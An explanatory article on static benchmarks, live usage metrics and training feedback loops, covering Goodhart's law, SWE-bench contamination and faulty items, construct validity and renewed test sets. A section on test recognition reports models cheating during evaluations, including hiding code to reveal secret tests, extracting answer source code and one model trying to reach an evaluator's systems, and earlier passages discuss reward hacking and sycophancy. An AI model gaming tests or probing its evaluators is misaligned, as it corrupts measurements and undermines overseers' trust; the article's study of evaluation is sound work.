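# Static benchmarks, continuous evaluation and the risk of optimising AI models against live metrics

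## What static benchmarks, live metrics and feedback loops are

Developers measure AI models in two main ways. They give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers, or they release the model and record how people use it. Published comparisons between models have long relied mostly on fixed tests. Some researchers and companies now want to rely more on continuous measurements from real use, and a few companies also use those measurements in training, so that each version of a model learns from users' reactions to the previous one. This may improve the model's work, or it may improve only the measurements, and it is hard to tell which has happened from the measurements alone.

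### How a fixed test produces a score

A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, which testers use for many models. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the University of Michigan's AI Laboratory, describes a benchmark as a collection of examples, such as multiple-choice questions, and a metric for how well a model did on them. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of right answers. MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions across many academic subjects, has about 15,000 items, so a model that gets 12,000 right scores about 80%. Testers can give a rival model the same items a year later and compare the two scores.

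Many tasks, such as writing a summary or an essay, have no single right answer. Testers compare the model's output with a human-written reference text, or ask another language model to grade it against a rubric. Model graders are fast, and other people can rerun them. But Jabbour and colleagues warn that these graders favour certain styles and may prefer their own output, so testers should check the grades against human judgement and pick a grader other than the model under test.

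Fixed tests became the norm because they measure every model under the same conditions, other people can repeat the results, and a well-chosen benchmark focuses a whole field on a hard problem. The white paper also describes their weaknesses. A model can fit the test without getting better at the work, and the items may leave out much of what users need. Once every strong model scores near the top, the test no longer separates them. As a test ages, its items or their answers get into models' training data, and this contamination raises scores for reasons unrelated to skill. One guard against it is a holdout, a set of items that nobody uses in training or tuning, so that they remain a fair check.

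### How developers collect a live metric

A live metric is a number that developers compute from how people use a deployed model. The product logs events, and the developer decides which of them to count. Suppose a chat service puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. In one week it gives a million answers, users rate 20,000 of them, and 15,000 of those ratings are positive. The developer reports 75% positive ratings, which leaves out the 98% of answers that nobody rated. Other live metrics don't require users to rate anything, such as how often programmers keep a suggested line of code or how often customers have to rephrase a question.

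All of these are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for the aim. The aim is what the developer or user wants from the model, whether or not anyone can measure it. A user may press thumbs-up because an answer was right or because it was pleasant. If pleasant answers get more approval than right ones, the metric favours sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest.

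Live metrics can also measure what a model is meant to achieve much more directly than any test item does. Jabbour and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants a model to summarise consultation transcripts for patients. Researchers can score the model's summaries against human-written ones, but the hospital's procurement officer may care most about clinicians' time, patients' health and the hospital's costs, which those scores don't measure. Once the model is in use, the hospital sets thresholds for these measures and watches for sudden shifts. A drop in the time saved might mean that clinical practice or the mix of patients has changed. Experts also review the output by hand, and engineers update the model when needed. Jabbour and colleagues offer this as an illustration and report no trial of it.

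One weakness of live metrics is that they move when the users change, even if the model stays the same. A flood of new customers can lower the share of thumbs-ups overnight. Developers get round this with an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. Say that 10,000 users see each version and each of them rates one answer; 60% approve of the old version's answers and 62% of the new version's. The standard error of the difference, roughly the amount by which chance alone would move it, is

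√( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where p is the approval rate in both groups together (0.61) and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. This comes to about 0.7 percentage points. The observed gap of two points is nearly three times as large, so luck is a poor explanation for it, and because chance decided who saw which version, the new version is very probably the cause. The result leaves open whether the new answers are more accurate or more flattering. For this reason developers often add guardrail metrics, numbers that a new version must not worsen by more than a set margin, whatever else improves.

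### How measurements change a model

In a feedback loop, developers use measurements of a deployed model to change that model, and then measure it again. A common way to build one is reinforcement learning with a reward model. A language model picks its words according to probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Developers collect ratings of these answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict an answer's rating. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats many times. Nobody has to define what a good answer is. If users rate long answers more highly, the reward model learns to give them higher scores, and the language model's answers grow longer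 whether or not the length helps anyone.

Developers commonly hold this process back with a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started from. Training then maximises

average predicted rating − β × KL divergence,

where β is a number that the developers choose. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

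The reactions used in such training can come from paid raters or customers. The company behind the code editor Cursor, for example, trains models on how its users respond.

### Three proposals that share a name

People who call for "continuous evaluation" may have any of three things in mind: renewing the test, measuring use, or training on the measurements.

A static benchmark becomes a renewed benchmark when its maintainers replace its items on a schedule so that models cannot have seen them. Answers are still right or wrong, and a developer who wants a higher score still needs a model that can handle questions it has not seen. Developers can tailor a model to the style of the test, and this month's items may be harder than last month's, but neither problem involves a live metric.

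Measuring use means computing live metrics for as long as the model is in service. These metrics can be misleading. They also have some influence on the product, since a team that always ships the winner of its A/B tests is selecting for the metric. But the team chooses among a few versions that its engineers built, and someone can review the winner and reject it.

Training on the measurements carries the greatest risk because it is the only case in which the live metric becomes the training target. Each small update moves the model towards whatever raises the metric, and no person reviews every step. In the hospital example, engineers who notice that clinicians are saving less time might find that the model garbles a new prescription form, and fix that fault. If they instead trained the model to maximise the same metric, minutes saved, they would reward any summary that a busy clinician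 approves quickly, including a short one that omits a drug warning.

Jabbour and colleagues ask for evaluation that is "holistic, dynamic, and continuous". They recommend renewing test items on a rolling basis and monitoring live metrics, and they want engineers to update models when the metrics shift. They leave open whether the metrics should also serve as the training score, and the rest of the white paper is compatible with either answer.

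### Goodhart's law

The standard warning about targets comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had a formula that linked the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates. In 1971 the Bank moved away from direct controls on lending. Within a couple of years broad money, which includes interest-bearing bank deposits, was growing far faster than the formula predicted. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, attributes much of this to banks starting to compete for deposits by paying much better rates. At one stage some borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight away. A narrower measure of money behaved much as before. Goodhart noticed that in other developed countries, the formula that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked as its preferred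 indicator.

Goodhart put this into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia: if a government relies on "a previously observed statistical regularity for control purposes", the regularity will collapse. The evidence behind the footnote was mixed. Critics blamed lax policy for the breakdown, and broad money did surge before inflation did. A clearer case followed when Margaret Thatcher's government made broad money its official target. The measure jumped by nearly 5% in a single month of 1980, after officials lifted a curb on deposits, and it kept growing fast. Yet inflation, by Goodhart's account, fell at about the rate the government had wanted.

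The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about the auditing of British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She drew on Hoskin (1996), who had already extended Goodhart's remark to "every measure which becomes a target" in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*. Both versions are more absolute than Goodhart's data could support. A more careful version is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody makes it a target. How quickly and in what way this happens varies from case to case.

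For example, the government set English hospitals a target of seeing emergency patients within four hours. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* reports Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that managers kept patients in ambulance queues until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission. Hospitals also put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds. The target used measured waiting time as a proxy for prompt care, but the measurement left out time spent in the ambulance queue.

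Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its training score in a way its designers did not intend. Over-optimisation is the broader term for optimising a proxy past the point where the intended goal stops improving or gets worse. Before that point, optimising the proxy can improve the goal, which is why people build feedback loops.

### Who argues for what

The case for continuous evaluation is that some failures appear only in use. A model's value to a hospital depends on the workflow around it, and both the workflow and the patients change after the purchase, so a test run before release cannot establish that value. Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, make a similar case for companies that buy AI products. They cite Devin, a coding agent from 2024 that had impressive benchmark results but performed unevenly in hands-on trials. They want teams to test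 each product workflow before release and again in production. Both lead organisations called Humane Intelligence that carry out such evaluations or build tools for them, so they have a stake in whether companies adopt this approach.

People who want to repair benchmarks value fixed tests because a shared set of questions lets anyone compare two models and find faults in the test. Two companies' thumbs-up rates are harder to compare because they come from different users and products, and outsiders cannot check them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, for example, defends benchmarks as a way of ranking models even where the scores themselves mean little. Jabbour and colleagues partly share this view. They want maintainers to look for errors in the questions and to check whether scores still differ between models, whether the tasks still resemble current work, and whether results agree with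 people's judgement of a model's usefulness.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), three scholars of technology and governance, raise a more basic doubt in their August essay *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. They argue that benchmarks and safety tests belong to the same competitive system as the models they assess, so pressure to score well will gradually make any test, including its replacement, less reliable. In their view AI makes this worse because a model can adapt to a measure without a person having to study the test and find a way round it. That describes a feedback loop well, but it fits an ordinary benchmark run less well, because testing a model does not by itself change the model's parameters. In that case the model can adapt only through the developer's next round of training.

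Gasser and colleagues call better benchmarks necessary, but they object to oversight that rests on a score, especially a single score that combines safety, fairness and performance, because a gain in one can hide a loss in another. They want overseers to consult several measures that constrain one another. On a platform that optimises for user engagement, they want engineers, outside researchers and affected users to meet periodically to ask who is being harmed, because the engagement figure does not measure harm. They cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found monitoring after release underdeveloped, and they add that such monitoring will also become less reliable as models and companies adapt to it. They therefore propose that every major evaluation framework carry a sunset clause, under which it lapses unless somebody shows that it still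 tracks what it was meant to track. They say that no institution of AI governance can yet work in this way.

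## Checking what a static benchmark can still tell you

A benchmark score can mislead in several ways, and each needs its own check. Anyone relying on a static benchmark can ask, in order, whether it is saturated, whether it is contaminated, whether its items are sound, whether it measures what its name suggests, and whether models behave differently when they recognise it. Published scores are usually enough to answer the first question, but answering the last may require access to a developer's internal systems.

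Much of the best recent evidence concerns one family of coding tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a change. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and that everything else still works, and the model must pass all of them. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Companies widely used this version to announce progress in coding. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

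### Is the test saturated?

A test is saturated once the strongest models all score near its ceiling. To find out, compare the gap between the leading models with the amount by which chance alone moves a score. For a model that gets a share p of n items right, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side. Scores of 79% and 81% are therefore too close to separate two models reliably, although comparing their answers item by item may help a little. Readers often have to calculate this themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

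The ceiling can also lie well below 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test. Its engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 500 problems. A model that failed all of those and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the leading model was already within three points of the highest score the test could fairly measure.

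A saturated test can still detect when a model gets worse. If a new version of a model drops from 80% to 60%, something has gone wrong. But the test can't show which of two leading models is better, or how much either has improved since it reached the ceiling.

### Is it contaminated?

OpenAI first noticed contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that staff considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the bug report did not explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before its answer, mentioned the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. The model had evidently learned this in training.

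The company then automated a test for memorisation. It gave GPT-5 everything about a problem, including the original human fix, and instructed it to question another model to find out what that model had memorised. GPT-5 had 15 turns and could change its approach after each one. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model had produced that GPT-5 had not supplied. If the rating was "strong", a second judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much. The three models tested, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had all memorised at least some problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from one sentence of a bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the report and the fix from just a problem's identification number.

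This proves that contamination happened, but not how much it affected scores. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but it doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised or how large the advantage was. Without those figures, nobody can subtract the effect from a published score.

Testers can estimate how much contamination inflates scores by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the results. Bean and colleagues cite such an experiment for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, in which scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination. They recommend that designers hold some items back from the start and put a canary string in the files, a unique marker that lets developers filter the test out of their training data.

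A contaminated score reflects both skill and memorised answers, in unknown proportions. Contamination also makes developers harder to compare, because one company's training data may contain more of the test than another's. Finding no contamination is weaker evidence than finding some, since the testers may have asked the model the wrong questions. A test can also become less informative without any leak. Bean and colleagues point out that when a whole field works to raise one score, it gradually selects techniques that suit that test.

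### Are its items sound?

People who know the subject can find faults in a benchmark's items by reading the questions and the marking scheme. OpenAI selected the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its earlier model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 so faulty that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely hard or impossible.

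In 49 of these problems, the tests require details that the bug report leaves out. One report is a request for a diagram tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation", but the report never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses a different one fails. In another 26 problems, the tests cover more than the report does. One of these is based on a change that fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests check all three although the report describes only one. The last seven problems had various other faults.

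The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. Problems known to be faulty make up 16.4% of all 500. The audit did not cover the other 362, which may have faults of the opposite kind, such as tests so lenient that wrong answers pass.

Testers can drop the bad items and score the rest if the faults affect every model equally. The faults here did not, because contamination and bad items compound each other. A programmer who fixes the bug properly but names the function differently fails, while a model that remembers the original fix passes, so such items reward memory over skill.

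In February OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer and more realistic tasks. Its contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But OpenAI had not yet audited the tasks in the same way. When it did, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents, which could run the code and inspect the tests, confirmed 200, or 27.4% of the whole set. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* dates the withdrawal to 8 July, less than five months after the recommendation.

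In the eight months before the retraction, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. The final figure is oddly high, because both sets of reviewers judged nearly a quarter of the tasks unfair to the model. That share leaves out broken tasks whose main fault was overly lenient tests, which help a model. A model that failed all the unfair tasks could score no more than about 77%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required, or the reviewers may have been too strict, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

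Three experts had approved every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, so expert review is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality by itself. It helps to know how many people checked each item and whether they looked at models' attempts as well as the questions. Such audits are getting easier. OpenAI notes that models can now find faults that used to take large teams of people to find.

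### Does it measure what its name says?

A test with sound, secret items can still measure something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. A test of "reasoning" has high construct validity if models that do well on it reason well.

Bean and colleagues ran the largest study so far of whether benchmarks measure what they claim to. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new benchmarks, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and had 29 experts read the rest. Of the 445 benchmarks that remained, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, which is common for topics like "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to.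 Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

These percentages are approximate. A single reviewer coded most of the papers. When two people coded the same 46, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, including some of the best-known ones.

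A benchmark can mislead when it only loosely fits the skill a buyer needs. Some benchmarks borrow questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. As Bean and colleagues explain, a model's score on those questions won't predict how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. A buyer who wants a model for engineering calculations would learn little from that score.

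The practical check is to write down the claim that a score is supposed to support and compare it with a sample of the items. Designers can go further and measure whether scores correlate with those on other tests of the same ability, but not with those on tests of something else. They can also separately test other skills the items require. GSM8K requires arithmetic as well as reasoning, so its creators gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths problems, but that people should be more careful when they cite it as evidence of "logical reasoning". Checks like this typically narrow the claim a score can support without invalidating the score.

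In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) doubted that any finite test could support claims about "general" ability. They compared benchmarks used for this purpose to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the world, but its last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues were discussing image and language tests of the 2010s. They objected to treating these tests as measures of general progress, but did not deny that the tests were useful.

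### Does the model behave differently when it recognises the test?

A static benchmark shows how a model ordinarily behaves only if the model approaches the test like ordinary work. Models that act as agents, running code and using tools over many steps, can instead look for the marking scheme.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods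 that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

The time horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
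| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none reported |

All three rows come from the same runs. Few tasks are long enough to show what a strong model can do, and Sol cheated on several of them. Counting those attempts as failures makes the model seem to reach its limit early, while counting them as successes puts the estimate well beyond the longest tasks in the test. Excluding them leaves METR with hardly any data on long tasks, which explains why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

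Sol does not seem to be a special case. According to Notes from the Circus, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat. One model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems.

Cheating on a test is different from recognising one. A model may exploit loopholes wherever it finds them, at work as well as in tests. Recognition matters most for tests of conduct, because a model that knows it is being tested could behave well only during the test. METR saw Sol show "substantial situational awareness" and reason about the evaluation environment, so Sol may have recognised that it was being tested. But METR did not compare Sol's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, so it is unknown whether Sol would have acted differently elsewhere.

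Testers read the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, and check transcripts for shortcuts. They can also reword the task, since METR believes that prompts and instructions affect how often models cheat. The best comparison is with records of the model doing ordinary work, which usually only the developer has.

METR found it mildly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. If a later model shows much less misconduct, METR would worry that it had learned to hide it, and tests before release could not settle the matter. OpenAI had avoided training on the chain of thought, which would have given the model a reason to conceal its intentions there. (OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

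For a capability test, the answer to this last question determines how to report the score, which should appear with the cheating rate and the result under each scoring rule. If a model seems to recognise a test of conduct, a good score shows only that it can behave well.

### The case that rankings survive

Researchers checked the tests used for older machine learning systems and found that they had stayed surprisingly reliable, even though Goodhart's law suggests that years of competition on a single test should make it unreliable.

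Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had by then spent almost a decade tuning models on the originals. The team took new pictures from the same sources, gave the people labelling them the same instructions, and tested ten years' worth of models on the new sets. Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%.

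There were three possible reasons for the drop. The new sample could have been unlucky, but with 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance should move a score by only about one point. Researchers could have tuned their models to the old pictures. In that case the newest models, with the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, and in fact they lost less than older ones. On ImageNet the two scores followed the line

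new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

so models that scored 70% and 80% on the old test would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one. The ten-point lead grew to eleven. That leaves the pictures themselves. When the team built a test from only the easiest of its new pictures, the models got almost exactly their original scores back. The new pictures were slightly harder, and the models were more sensitive to this than anyone had assumed.

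The order of the models barely changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the boom in deep learning, was 64th on both ImageNet tests. The first model fell to third and the fourth rose to first, but those two had identical scores on the new pictures.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants can submit predictions repeatedly, within limits, and see their score on one part of the test data, but Kaggle hides their score on the rest until the end. If entrants were tuning their submissions to the visible part, their visible scores should be higher than their hidden ones. Mostly they weren't, even in a competition with 35,000 submissions. Among the top entries, the difference was typically below one percentage point. The few large gaps came from competitions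 with other problems, such as a visible test set of only 90 items. The researchers suggest using at least 10,000 items as protection, far more than SWE-bench Verified or SWE-bench Pro has.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. He grants most of the criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and that scores give a skewed picture of what models can do, but argues that the rankings still hold. Researchers made a dataset called ImageNot that was similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible otherwise. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, and says that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets.

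On this view, benchmarks are good for choosing between methods but bad for describing what a model can do. In arg min's *Benchmarking Culture*, Benjamin Recht adds that machine learning has no foundation other than evaluation, and that researchers persuade one another by sharing data and code. Hardt defends benchmarks but sees their flaws. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine says he considers them broken but fixable.

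The Kaggle study supports only part of this. Roelofs and colleagues left changes in rank out of their analysis because, when thousands of entries have nearly equal scores, chance alone changes their order. Their results show that repeated use of a test distorts the scores little, as long as nobody sees the answers.

### Whether the defence holds for language models

Language models may not meet that proviso. Kaggle entrants never saw the correct answers to the test, and the ImageNet models learned from a separate set of training pictures. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include the test and its answers. The older studies show that people can consult a test's scores for years without spoiling it, but they don't show what happens when models have been trained on the answers.

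The ImageNot result also depended on equal preparation, since every model started from scratch on the same data. Language models have had different training, much of it undisclosed, so one may have been trained on thousands of questions similar to a test's and another on hardly any in that format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings change a good deal between closely related tests, such as the maths tests GSM8K and MathQA.

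The remedy in that paper is to train each model before testing it. Earlier researchers had given every model the same extra training for the task before comparing them, and the rankings then agreed much better. The new method needs no separate training set, because each model learns from one example and then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA again became much more alike, and rankings that already agreed did not change.

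So Hardt's defence carries over to language models as long as testers first even out the models' preparation. This is hard to do with commercial models, because outsiders usually can't retrain them. A ranking after extra training also shows how well a model could perform with practice, when a buyer wants to know how it performs as sold. Equal preparation wouldn't help with cheating either. Sol's ranking, for example, depends on how the scorer counts the attempts in which it cheated. Counting them as failures puts Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, while counting them as successes makes its time horizon more than twenty times as long.

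### What developers of safety benchmarks do with them

Safety benchmarks test whether a model produces hate speech, dangerous advice or other harmful output. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who build these benchmarks (*Between Rigor and Reality*, 2026). Those who worked in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to check their own companies' products. They relied on internal methods: deliberately attacking the model to find weaknesses, reading user logs and collecting feedback. One described this as an ecosystem that "constantly adapts".

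All five developers knew how benchmarks lose validity over time. One said that a test question is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and he gave each dataset an expected expiry date. Another described Goodhart's law in her own words. Only the developer who set expiry dates updated his benchmark regularly; the others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Updating takes time and money, and new data can be hard to get. One developer had meant to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anybody used it.

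Validity is also harder to establish for safety. A developer who worked on mental health needed many training sessions and several rounds of labelling to get experts to agree on which answers were harmful, because psychiatrists disagree. Another developer thought such disagreement was legitimate and wanted tests to record the range of opinion, because what people see as a stereotype varies around the world.

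Five people, mostly from the researchers' own professional networks, can't represent the field. But their accounts agree that the people with evidence that a test has gone stale rarely maintain it, a weakness that no audit of test items would reveal. Li and colleagues want benchmark developers to get regular feedback from deployed products, and they want common rules for when to retire a test. They would keep public benchmarks because companies rarely show their internal evaluations to outsiders.

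### What only a fixed test can do

Developers can run a fixed test before release, whereas a live metric needs users, so it can reveal a danger only after people have encountered it. This matters most for rare and severe failures, such as a model helping someone commit a serious crime, where a developer can't responsibly wait for the first case to appear in the logs.

Developers can also repeat a fixed test exactly. OpenAI could run o3 on the same problems 64 times and separate those it always solved from those it solved by luck. If someone finds a fault in the scoring, a developer can correct the results for both old and new models. Nobody can go back and show last month's users a different answer to the question they asked then. An A/B test compares two versions fairly, but only among the users who were there that week.

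A fixed test lets outsiders compare models from competing companies, which live metrics from different products rarely allow. Because the problems, solutions and tests in SWE-bench Verified were public, people could find its faults, but the material also ended up in training data. OpenAI now favours tests with private items, which are less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check their quality.

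## Renewing the test with fresh questions, real traffic and public voting

Renewing a test's questions avoids the trade-off between secrecy and outside scrutiny. If maintainers keep replacing the questions, they can publish the old ones for anyone to inspect, because new scores no longer depend on them. New questions can come from recent publications, records of real use, or members of the public who ask their own and judge the answers.

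### Questions with dates on them

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training data ended. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, give LiveBench as an example of a test that relies on this. LiveBench draws on recent sources and scores answers objectively. LiveCodeBench does the same for programming. Contest websites regularly publish new problems, each with a date and a set of tests that a correct program must pass. Testers score a model only on problems published after its training data ends. They can also score it separately on older problems. A much lower score on the new problems suggests that the model had memorised some of the old ones, although the newer contests may simply be harder.

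SWE-rebench applies this method to bug fixing. It uses hidden tests, as SWE-bench does, but an automated pipeline continuously refreshes the tasks. New tasks deal with leaks but not with flawed tasks, since a new bug report can leave out a required function name just as easily as an old one.

Using only fresh questions also makes scores less precise. To compare two models fairly, testers can use only the problems published after both models' training data ended. Suppose a contest site publishes 400 suitable problems a year and the newer model's data ended two months ago. That leaves about 67 problems, so a score of 60% has a standard error of six percentage points. Testers can reduce the error by waiting for more problems, but by then there will be a newer model to test.

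New tests don't stay difficult for long either. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 42.9% of those under two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. Maintainers therefore need harder questions as well as newer ones, which makes scores hard to compare over time.

### Linking one version to the next

Suppose the maintainers of a 1,000-item test use it to test an old model in January. In June they replace 600 of the items, keep the other 400, and test a new model.

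| | Old model, January version | New model, June version |
|---|---|---|
| 400 shared items | 240 right (60%) | 280 right (70%) |
| 600 other items, different in each version | 460 right (77%) | 380 right (63%) |
| All 1,000 items | 700 right (70%) | 660 right (66%) |

The new model scores ten points higher than the old one on the items that both answered, even though its total is lower. The June replacements must therefore be harder than the items they replaced. Adding the ten points to the old model's total gives an estimate of 80% for the new model on the January version.

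This overstates gains near the top of the scale, where there is less room to improve, so it is better to use odds. On the shared items, the old model's odds of a right answer were 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the new model's were 70 to 30, or 2.33, which is 1.56 times as high. The old model's odds on the whole January version were also 2.33. Multiplying them by 1.56 gives estimated odds of 3.63 for the new model, or a score of about 78%.

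The link depends entirely on the shared items. With 400 of them, the standard error of the ten-point difference is about 3.4 points. With 40, it would be nearly 11 points, which is larger than the difference itself. The shared items are also the oldest in the June version, so they are the most likely to be in the new model's training data. If the new model had memorised the answers to just 20 items that it would otherwise have got wrong, half of its lead would be spurious. Testers can avoid relying on the shared items by running the old model on all the June items, as long as its developer still offers it.

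### Replaying old conversations

Developers can also draw fresh test items from their own logs. They take a stored conversation, delete the old model's last answer, and have the new model answer instead. A person or a grading model then compares the two answers or checks the new one for a particular fault. Repeating this over thousands of conversations gives an estimate of how the new model will behave with real users before its release. OpenAI calls its version of this method production evaluations.

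Replayed requests are as varied as real use because they come from it. They also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters for tests of conduct. But a replay is realistic for only one answer, because the user's next message in the log responded to the old model, and nobody knows what the user would have written to the new one. If the model acts on files or websites, the developer has to simulate those too. The log also reflects what people thought the old model could do, so it may contain few requests that only the new model can handle.

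Replay tests can also be contaminated. A company that trains on its users' conversations must keep the replayed ones out of training. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see the logs.

### Scoring what developers did with a suggestion

A replayed conversation shows the new answer but not how the user would have reacted to it. In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used programmers' actual reactions to score review bots. These bots read a proposed change to a software project (a pull request) and comment on possible faults. No hidden test can determine whether a comment was useful, so the researchers checked whether the programmer acted on it.

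Every day their software searches GitHub's public records for pull requests on which any of 25 bots has commented, and takes up to 500 per bot. It collects the code from before and after the review and discards pull requests that nobody merged into the project. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, lists the bot's suggestions, lists the problems that the programmer fixed afterwards, and matches the two lists. Say that a bot makes four suggestions, the programmer fixes five problems, and three of these match. The bot's precision, the share of its suggestions that match a fix, is 75%. Its recall, the share of fixes that it had suggested, is 60%. The default score, F1, combines them:

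F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 67%.

More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the bot's review. The programmer may have disagreed with the bot or never read its comments, so the default filters exclude these cases. The filters also exclude pull requests opened by other bots, and overall they keep 41% of the data.

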